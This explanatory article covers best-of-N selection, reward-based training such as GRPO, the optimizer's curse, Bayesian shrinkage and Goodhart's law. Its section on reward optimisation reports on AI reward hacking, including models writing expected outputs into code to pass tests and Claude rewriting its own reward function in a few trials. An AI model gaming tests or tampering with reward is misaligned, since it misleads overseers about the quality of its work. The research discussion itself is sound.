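Developers often want higher scores without changing the model's other behaviour much. They measure the change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one and averages it over the answers the new model returns. It is zero when the probabilities haven't changed.

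For best-of-N, that ratio is the multiplier N × u^(N−1), and its logarithm is log N + (N − 1) × log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, so the divergence is:

log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 at N = 4 and 3.17 at N = 64. Many papers treated it as exact, but its derivation assumes that the same answer never appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is therefore an upper bound. In their example, where a model gives two answers with equal probability, selection can at most make the better answer certain. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. For the three-answer model above, the true divergence at N = 4 is 0.52, against a bound of 0.64.

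The formula is accurate for long texts, where repeats are rare. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the gap at N = 64 is below 0.01, according to a result by Beirami and colleagues.

Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N falls less than one percentage point short of the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence, which is a strong result for such a simple method. However, a small divergence doesn't guarantee that other qualities stay the same. In their experiments, answer length varied widely in ways the estimated divergence did not reflect.

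Best-of-N can return only answers that the base model wrote. It raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of N, so if the model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns one at most 64 times in a million, even with a perfect verifier. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this limit is practical rather than absolute. A typical language model gives every permitted string some probability above zero, but that probability may be too small for the string to appear in any feasible number of samples.

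### Training on reward

Training can make a rare answer common by changing the model itself. In *policy-gradient* training, the model writes an answer, a reward model or verifier scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters:

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log P(answer)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. If the reward is above a baseline, such as the average reward, the program moves the parameters in that direction and the answer becomes more likely. If the reward is below the baseline, the program moves them the opposite way. Ronald Williams set out this method, REINFORCE, in 1992, and later methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) refine it.

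Suppose a model has only two possible answers. It stores one adjustable number for each, both starting at 0, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its number, so each answer starts at 50%. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. If the model writes the right answer, a training step changes the numbers to 0.25 for right and −0.25 for wrong, which raises the probability of the right answer to 62%. If the model writes the wrong answer, the reward is below the baseline, and the step makes the same change. Repeated steps push the probability of the right answer towards 100% without ever comparing the two answers and picking one.

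*DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question as its baseline. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and a verifier gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the other six. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The training program then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, within limits on the size of each update.

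Like best-of-N, GRPO draws several answers to a question (for example, eight) and scores them, but it learns from all of them and returns none to a user. It also needs at least one of the answers to be correct. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every adjusted score is zero and the question adds nothing to the reward part of the update.

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Even the optimal model for this objective would not always give the top-scoring answer. Gui and colleagues explain that it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the three-answer model above, with the scores as rewards and β = 4, the optimal model gives the excellent answer 34% of the time, the same as best-of-4,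 but gives the poor answer 28% of the time, compared with 13% for best-of-4. Lowering β to 1 raises the share of excellent answers to about 95%.

Training can also reproduce the effect of picking the best of several answers. Gui and colleagues generated eight answers per question and trained a model on the best and worst of each set, so that one answer from the trained model would resemble the best of eight from the original model. The comparison, which takes a lot of computation, then happens during training instead of every time someone asks a question.

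### What happens after training

In ordinary use, a trained language model's parameters are fixed and no reward model runs. The model generates a single answer token by token rather than choosing from a list of complete answers. A reasoning model may write out several approaches and then settle on one, but that comparison is part of the text it generates, and the approach it chooses is not necessarily the one that would have received the highest reward in training.

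Some systems always take the most probable next token, a setting called greedy decoding. This is an argmax over probability, not reward, and it covers only one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding takes X. If the most likely continuation after X has probability 0.5 and the only continuation after Y has probability 1, the chosen answer has probability 0.3, while the answer starting with Y has probability 0.4.

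### Does training on reward produce a reward maximiser?

A trained model could still pursue reward without running an explicit argmax if it had learned to plan its actions around earning reward. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training is unlikely to produce such a model. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In his account, reward acts on the agent from outside by strengthening the computations that came before it.

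Turner gives the example of a robot that receives reward when a person presses a button after the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it during training. If the goal is the only red object in every training task, training favours reaching red objects just as much as obtaining reward.

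Turner accepts that some algorithms aim at reward. He calls AIXI "explicitly a reward-maximizer". He also describes value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations before it until the agent's choices are optimal. Theorems guarantee optimal choices only under conditions such as trying everything often enough. He considers this unrealistic because an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

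Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. The difference matters when completing the task does not earn the most reward. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that a model might acquire the aim of completing tasks early on, when doing so also earns the most reward, and then avoid the experiences that would change that aim.

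Much of this dispute depends on what the model tries during training. Policy-gradient training will strengthen actions that earn reward without doing the task if the model often tries them, but the extra reward has no effect if it never does. The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, records the writer Gwern Branwen's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. His case is strongest for systems that search ahead, because a deeper search relies less on learned habits and more on the actual result.

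Turner returned to the question in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models began to exploit faulty tests. He argues that a model that writes the expected outputs into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to score well, but does not necessarily care about reward itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could rewrite its own reward function but did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is limited evidence, since a model can seek reward without tampering with the reward function, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test of why a model acted as it did. He also withdrew one of his original arguments because it assumed that agents would form their aims before they knew what reward was, whereas language models have already read about reward when reward-based training starts.

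One reader replied that the distinction makes little practical difference, because a model that does whatever would raise an untampered score behaves almost the same as one whose goal is the reward. This is a fair point when deciding whether to trust an output, since in both cases a high score may come from something other than a good answer.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a separate argument that doesn't depend on what a model aims at. They define the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* as the belief that a trained model achieves the best possible result on its objective, and they argue that it is almost certainly false. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

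- *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible function, and the ideal one may be among those it cannot represent.
- *Estimation error* arises because training uses a limited sample of situations. A model that learned to recognise insects from photographs on leaves may fail when the background changes.
- *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for that sample.

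Suppose an ideal model would earn an average reward of 0.95 in real use, and the best model the network can represent would earn 0.93. The model that does best on the training sample might earn 0.88 in real use, and the model that training actually produces might earn 0.86. The three errors would be 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02.

Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more, but the last one, the optimisation error, can be negative because stopping early sometimes improves performance on new situations. Their conclusion still holds, because the total shortfall cannot be negative and would be zero only if the errors vanished or cancelled exactly. But the argument doesn't show how large the shortfall is. A model can miss the exact maximum and still be excellent, and someone who relies on it has to measure how well it does.

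### Systems that generate and select

Several recent systems combine trained language models with an explicit choice among their outputs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), the options are computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and a function that runs any version of it and returns one or more scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database, asks Gemini language models to change them, scores the new versions and adds promising ones to the database. The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the highest-scoring one, because a program with a middling score may lead to a much better one.

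This loop eases the main limit of best-of-N because each prompt contains earlier successes, so the models can write programs they would almost never have produced from the original request. One result was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method used 49. Anyone can verify such a method exactly by algebra. Another task was assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. There, the score came from a simulator, so a high score was only a prediction. Google then measured the chosen rule in use and reported that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

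Google's AI co-scientist ranks scientific hypotheses, which it can't score by running a function. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a tournament in which a language model compares hypotheses two at a time, with a simulated debate for the leading ones. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo scale used in chess, then gains points for wins and drops points for losses. Other parts of the system refine and combine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament. Scientists receive the top-ranked hypotheses with a research overview and decide which to test.

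An Elo rating measures how well a hypothesis does against the others, as judged by the model, so a hypothesis can rank first even when all of them are false. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This supports the ranking for questions of that type, but a new hypothesis has no known answer to check against, and laboratory tests of a few selected hypotheses cannot show how often the top-rated one is right.

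DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name, is trained with GRPO and uses selection after training. For its most demanding runs, the model writes 64 proofs of a theorem in ordinary mathematical language and checks each one 64 times. A proof's score is the average of its checks. The system keeps the 64 highest-scoring proofs, has the model fix the problems the checks found, and adds the new versions to the pool. It stops after 16 rounds, or once a proof passes all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest. Unlike a proof verified in Lean, a proof that passes all 64 checks could still be wrong, because the same model writes and checks the proofs and may overlook the same mistake every time.

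## Why does the winning option usually turn out worse than its score?

Suppose a system scores three options that are all worth exactly zero. The scores are unbiased, so their errors average zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the option with the largest error, so the winner's score averages 0.85 even though the winner is worth zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) used this example in *The Optimizer's Curse* to explain the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the chosen option's score to exceed its true value.

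### What makes the gap larger

When all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between the winner's score and its true value depends only on the number of options and the size of the errors.

| Options | Average gap, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

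Doubling the size of the errors doubles the gap between the winner's score and its true value. Lengthening the list has a weaker effect, since going from 1,000 options to a million raises the gap by only half. If the errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the average gap cannot exceed √(2 ln n) of those standard deviations for n options, even if some options are better than others.

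Differences in true value make the gap smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but a programming error made the gap appear to shrink too fast. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures, including these:

| Difference between neighbouring true values | Average gap | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
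| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave a gap of 0.22 for a difference of 1, less than half the correct figure. The gap shrinks because errors rarely decide the winner when one option is far better than the others.

The average gap can't be negative if the scores are unbiased. As before, s is the score, v the true value, w the winner and b the best listed option. Averaging over the possible errors gives:

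average s(w) ≥ average s(b) = v(b) ≥ average v(w)

The first step holds because w always scores at least as high as b. The second holds because the errors don't affect which option is b, so its score is unbiased. The third holds because no option on the list is better than b. The errors don't have to be normal or independent. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages, and relates it to overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data.

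Auctions have a similar problem, called the *winner's curse*. *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell that Smith and Winkler cite, discusses it in bidding for oil leases. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million to any of three companies. Each company estimates the field's value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of $20 million, then bids its estimate. The highest bid averages $117 million, so the winner loses an average of $17 million. The winning bidder pays the inflated figure, whereas a system that chooses from its own list loses money only if it also uses the score for something else, such as deciding how much to spend.

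### When an inflated score belongs to a good choice

Suppose the true values of 1,000 options and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the winner's true value is on average half its score, or about 2.3.

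| Choice | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Random option | 0 |
| Highest-scoring option (average score 4.6) | 2.3 |
| Best option | 3.2 |

The winner is worth only half its score, but choosing it gains about 71% of what a perfect ranking would gain over a random pick. No other way of choosing from these scores does better on average, because an option with a higher score always has a higher expected true value. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The optimizer may be choosing well, and the "curse" is that the estimate of what the choice will achieve is too high.

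Even when the system picks the right plan from the list, an inflated score can cause a bad decision if someone compares it with a figure from outside the list. If carrying out the winning plan costs 3 units, a score of 4.6 suggests a profit of 1.6. But the plan is worth 2.3 on average, so carrying it out loses 0.7 on average, which is worse than doing nothing.

The bias also affects plans that contain later choices. Gelman describes a decision tree in which the planner will face one of many situations and then choose between two options. A simple way to estimate the tree's value is to average the higher score from each situation. If the two options are always equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each chosen score is 0.56 too high on average. Averaging over 100 situations doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward in every one of them. In 2007, Gelman, Rogard and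 Lu compared two corrections, one based on repeated simulation and the other on a statistical model of all the situations together.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

If a system knows how much true values vary and how large the errors are, it can work out how much of each score to believe. Let m be the average true value of options of this kind, τ the standard deviation of their true values, and σ the standard deviation of the error. If true values and errors are normal, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of a true value v, given a score s, proportional to:

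exp(−(v − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(s − v)²/2σ²)

The first factor is the *prior*, which describes how likely each true value is before scoring. The second describes how likely the score is for a given true value. Their product is another normal curve, so its average is at its peak. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives (v − m)/τ² = (s − v)/σ², and solving for v gives:

expected true value = m + k × (s − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

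Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because k, which lies between 0 and 1, moves the score towards the average. In the example with 1,000 options, k is 1/2, so a score of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3, which is what the winner is worth on average. The formula doesn't contain the number of options. If the options are independent and the prior is correct, then once the system has accounted for an option's own score, the other options' lower scores add no information about its true value.

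Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if every option has the same prior and error size, but it can reverse the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and a system compares a plan it has only guessed about with one it has tested.

| Plan | Score | Standard deviation of error | k | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed | 10 | 10 | 25/125 = 0.20 | 2.0 |
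| Tested | 8 | 2 | 25/29 = 0.86 | 6.9 |

Shrinking the scores changes the highest-scoring option from the guessed plan to the tested one. The guessed plan would need a score above 34 to win.

On a long list, options with unreliable scores can fill the top of the ranking. Suppose half the options in the 1,000-option example have errors with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1. The highest score among these 500 averages 12.5, compared with 4.3 among the other 500, so argmax almost always picks an unreliable option. That option is worth only 0.7 on average, whereas the highest-scoring reliable option is worth 2.1. The errors therefore lead to a worse choice as well as an inflated estimate, and shrinkage corrects both.

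These corrections are only as good as the prior. If τ were 20 instead of 5, the scores of the guessed and tested plans would shrink to 8.0 and 7.9, and the guessed plan would narrowly win. A long list can help estimate τ, because the variance of the scores is approximately τ² + σ². If the scores have a variance of 2 and repeated tests show that the errors have a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 1. With only two or three options, this estimate is very rough.

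### When the very top is a warning sign

In the examples so far, raising an option's score always raises its expected true value as long as the size of its error stays the same. But when the chooser doesn't know which scores are reliable, a higher score can mean a lower expected value. Denrell and Liu (2012) studied this in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They looked at performance that depends partly on luck, where an early success can make later ones more likely. The best results may then come mostly from people whose early luck led to their later success.

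A simplified example shows how this happens. Each contestant plays ten rounds. Skill is the chance of winning a round on merit, and it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across contestants. The rounds are independent for half the contestants, while for the other half the first result repeats in all ten rounds. An observer sees only each contestant's number of wins.

| Wins out of 10 | Average skill |
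|---|---|
| 7 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.71 |

Everyone with nine wins played independent rounds, but about 85% of those with ten wins needed only one success, so ten wins are weaker evidence of skill than nine. An observer who wants the most skilled contestant should choose someone with nine. The same problem could affect an AI system that scores an answer by counting approvals from ten checkers. If some sets of checkers all repeat the first one's verdict, unanimous approval may be weaker evidence of a good answer than nine approvals.

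*A normative theory of luck* explains that in Denrell and Liu's model, exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early luck can outweigh merit. The conclusion depends on how much reliability varies. If every contestant played independent rounds, those with ten wins would be the most skilled on average.

Repeated selection can also stop helping when luck lasts. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. The share of highly skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a normal distribution, but when luck came from a distribution with far more extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back towards the original 50%. Firms needed extreme performance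 to survive the longest, and that came more often from extreme luck than from high skill.

When the simulation drew new luck for every firm in every period, the share of skilled firms rose under both distributions. A firm then had to pass a series of separate tests, and luck in one did not help it in the next.

### Measuring the winner again

A new, independent measurement can replace an inflated score. In the 1,000-option example, the winner's original score averages 4.6, but a second score with a fresh error averages 2.3, which is the winner's average true value. This works without a prior, and only the winner needs a second test. But if the system retests ten finalists and chooses the one with the highest new score, that score is inflated too, though usually by less. An unbiased figure for the final winner would then require a third measurement.

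The error in the second measurement must be independent of the error in the first. If a reward model overrates an answer because of its confident tone, it will probably do so again on a second run. It is more useful to test the answer's actual effects, for example by running a program on new inputs or trying a plan on a small scale.

Splitting a data set can fail to make an option's evaluation independent of its selection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined decision rules learned from data, such as a rule for assigning treatments. Analysts often fit a model that predicts what would have happened under a different decision, then use it to estimate how much the new rule would help. The paper found that these methods can produce large, stable estimated gains of around 60% when the true effect is zero. Published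 studies have reported gains of 22–75%, so a spurious gain can look like a real one. The problem can persist even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analysts choose and evaluate the rule on separate samples. Analysts can avoid relying on the model's predictions by trying out the chosen rule and observing the results.

Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which is a case of the optimizer's curse. Correcting this is the best-known use of a second, independent estimate in machine learning. Suppose two next actions are both worth 10, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The higher estimate averages 11.1, and Q-learning uses this inflated figure to update the value of the previous action.

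Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) demonstrated the problem with roulette. Almost every one-dollar bet lost about five cents on average, but after 100,000 rounds of updates, a Q-learning agent with a common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at more than $20. His solution was to keep two sets of values, Q1 and Q2, and update one of them at random after each step. When the agent updates Q1, it uses Q1 to choose the next action and Q2 to value it:

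target = r + γ × Q2(s′, a*), where a* = argmax of Q1(s′, a′)

When it updates Q2, the two swap roles. The errors in Q2 did not help a* win, so they don't systematically inflate its value. But Q1 sometimes picks an inferior action, so the target can underestimate the best action's value.

The original two-table method is now mainly of historical interest. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted it to neural networks in 2015. In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3, which trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. This approach is still common in robot control. Policy-gradient methods for language models, such as GRPO, don't take a maximum over learned action values, so they avoid this source of bias. The bias returns if a developer uses best-of-N after training and treats the winner's score as an estimate of its quality.

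### Correcting the margin of error

Selection also makes ordinary margins of error too narrow. A 95% confidence interval for a single normal score extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side. When the options are all equally good, the interval around the highest score contains the winner's true value only 78% of the time with ten options, and almost never with 1,000.

One solution is to use the union bound to widen the interval enough to cover every option at once. For 1,000 options, the interval extends about 4.06 standard deviations on either side of the score. It is valid whichever option wins, but it is just as wide when one option is far ahead as when many are close.

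Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a more flexible method in *Inference on Winners* (2024). It accounts for the fact that the winner outscored its rivals, which rules out low scores. Suppose two options have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the winner scores 2. The corrected estimate is the true value at which, given the runner-up's score, a winning score would be equally likely to be above or below 2.

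| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 |
| 1.9 | −4.8 |

When the winner is far ahead, selection barely matters and the estimate stays close to 2. When the scores are almost equal, the estimate can drop from 2 to −4.8, which is not very plausible. The intervals can also be extremely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore also proposed a hybrid method, which limits the correction by using a wider interval that covers all the options.

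Their method needs a good description of the errors but no prior. It gives an interval that covers the winner's true value at a stated rate, while shrinkage can also change which option wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. A company that only wants the best of several product designs cares about *regret*, the value it loses by not choosing the best one. If it also has to justify the cost of launching the design, it needs an accurate estimate of the winner's value.

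### Is Bayesian correction practical advice?

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, so they often rank charities by uncertain estimates. They have long disagreed about how to correct these rankings, and the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page lists 14 posts on the subject. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) recommended Bayesian shrinkage and called the solution "straightforward". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also supported Bayesian adjustment but thought people could rarely do it well with an explicit formula. He preferred to state an intuitive judgement openly and let others challenge it.

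In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, accepted that shrinkage may work well for an organisation with plenty of data on its past estimates and their results. But he objected that most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are entirely new. People may then invent a prior, for example by treating every outcome as equally likely, which he argued mistakes ignorance for a probability distribution. He also argued, against Karnofsky, that people whose intuitions amount to a prior should be able to draw it and do the calculation, and that if they can't, calling their judgement Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

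Smith's objection is strongest when the choice of prior decides the result, as it did for the guessed and tested plans. But leaving scores uncorrected still requires a judgement, because it gives the same estimates as a prior with unlimited spread, where k equals 1. Smith suggested favouring options that look good under several different models. This can help if the models make different mistakes, although selection can also inflate the number of models that support the winner. If a funder picks the charity that the most models support, that charity will tend to have more support than it deserves.

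GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes a compromise in which analysts reduce doubtful inputs instead of shrinking the final estimate. One study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income, but nobody had replicated the result and it seemed implausibly large, so GiveWell counts only 13% of the effect. It takes the results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because several well-run trials support them. Its analysts find it easier to judge the plausibility of an effect on income than that of a final cost-effectiveness figure.

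Noah Haber recommended ranking programmes by a cautious estimate, such as the 20th percentile of possible results. GiveWell replied that this would correct twice for the same uncertainty, because its inputs already include sceptical adjustments. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Tanae Rao instead applied an explicit Bayesian adjustment to GiveWell's final estimates and argued for measuring uncertainty throughout its models. GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't know whether its adjustments are correct, since it rarely observes the true effects.

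An AI system that makes many similar choices may be able to use past results to estimate how much to discount a winning score. A program that repairs software could record the score of each edit it selects and whether the edit worked. If edits that score around 90% work 60% of the time, the developer can use 60% as the estimate for the next such edit instead of choosing a prior by intuition. The record needs updating when the system changes, because an edit with the same score would probably be less likely to work if the list of candidates were longer or the scorer less reliable.

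## What happens when the score measures the wrong thing?

Random errors inflate the winner's score, but the highest-scoring option may still be the best choice. A score that measures the wrong thing can cause more damage because it differs systematically from the true value. Suppose a company scores its support chatbot's replies by how quickly customers end the conversation. A quick ending usually means that the chatbot solved the problem, but a search through enough replies may turn up one that ends the conversation by insulting the customer.

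*Goodhart's law* describes this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a score can break its link to the goal:

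- *Regressional*: the score is true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse is an example, as when the winner of 1,000 options scored 4.6 on average but was worth 2.3.
- *Extremal*: the score tracks true value for ordinary options but not for extreme ones. Wind-speed instruments may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so a rule that predicts damage from everyday readings can fail in a severe storm.
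- *Causal*: acting on the score changes its relationship to the goal. An energy company may choose a site for its windmills by measured wind speed, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the score. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

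Choosing from a fixed list is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. The causal effect also requires someone to intervene in the world, and the adversarial effect requires a second agent. That agent can be an AI model, such as one that writes the expected outputs into its code to pass a test.

Because of the extremal effect, a score can look accurate in testing and then fail badly. Suppose the true value of an answer x hundred words long is 10x − x², so extra length helps up to 500 words and hurts after that. A developer tests only answers of up to 200 words, finds that the formula 8x is never off by more than 1 point, and adopts it as the score.

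| Length in words | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 9 |
| 200 | 16 | 16 |
| 500 | 40 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0 |

If the list includes all four lengths, argmax returns the 1,000-word answer, which is worth nothing. The guarantee for scores with a limited error doesn't help, because the limit of 1 point holds only for the lengths the developer tested.

### Goodhart's curse

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. A system that maximises a score tends to choose options whose scores are far above their true value, even without any intent to cheat. A more powerful search makes this worse because it finds more options whose scores are too high.

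Suppose an AI system scores plans by how many smiles they produce. In ordinary life, happier people smile more, so a plan that made people happy would score well. But a plan to cover the planet with tiny pictures of smiling faces would score far higher.

One possible remedy is for the system to treat its score as an uncertain estimate of what people value and avoid plans whose scores are very uncertain. But the designer then has to specify how the system measures its uncertainty. If the system is wrongly confident about some plans, a wide search will tend to find them.

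The top-scoring option can still be a good choice despite Goodhart's curse. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, as in the earlier example of 1,000 options, a higher score still means a higher expected true value. The practical problem is telling whether a score behaves this way or like a count of smiles.

### An error that weaker search had hidden

A faulty score can go unnoticed if the search is too weak to find the options it overrates. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a case in machine translation. The model's score for each possible German translation of an English sentence was the translation's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

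Most translation systems used *beam search*, which builds translations one token at a time and keeps only the n most probable partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slower program that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token lowers a translation's probability, so the program can discard a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

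They compared the methods on 2,169 sentences. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

| Search method | Missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable next token) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. Multiplying probabilities favours short translations. A good translation with 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would score higher. The problem was worse for long sentences, and the empty translation scored highest for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

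Simple corrections gave limited improvement. When Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as the original, exact search returned many that were only 30–50% as long. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length produced translations of about the right length. But on the sentences used for this test, exact search with this correction scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

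*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, shows BLEU peaking at a beam size of 10 and then falling as wider searches returned shorter translations. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) states that the empty translation often scores highest, and extends exact search from the single highest-scoring translation to the top k. Researchers can then compare models of different sizes and training methods without search errors hiding the models' faults.

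### Why the shape of the error matters

The average size of a score's errors says little about the top of a long list. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, with a true value of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two reward models score them:

- Model A adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every answer's true value.
- Model B gives the exact true value, except that one answer in 10,000, chosen at random, gets a score of 50.

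Both have a mean squared error of about 0.25, but they behave very differently as the list grows.

| Answers on the list | Winner correct, model A | Winner correct, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 10% |

Model B is better for lists of 10 or 100 answers because its scores are almost always exact. But a list of 10,000 will probably contain an answer with a score of 50. That answer wins, and it has only a 10% chance of being correct.

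Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general limit on how much such faults can matter. If a fault affects only the top-scoring fraction d of a model's answers, it changes the winner's average true value by at most N × d times the range of true values, where N is the number of answers on the list. The fault therefore has little effect until N approaches 1/d, so good test results on lists of up to 1,000 answers cannot rule out a decline at 100,000.

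### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Gui, Shao and colleagues also work out what happens as the list grows without limit. They assume that the score is the true value plus an error, that the error is independent of the true value, and that the true value has upper and lower limits.

The simplest case again has true values of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. An answer with a score of s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. If p(x) is the probability density of an error of size x, Bayes' rule gives:

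odds of being correct, given s = odds before scoring × p(s − 1) / p(s)

If 10% of answers are correct, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9. What matters is how much more common an error of s − 1 is than an error of s:

- For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the ratio is exp((2s − 1)/2σ²). It grows without limit, so a high enough score makes it almost certain that the answer is correct.
- A *Laplace* error has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/b), where b sets its scale. For any score above 1, the ratio is exp(1/b). Raising the score further therefore adds no evidence.
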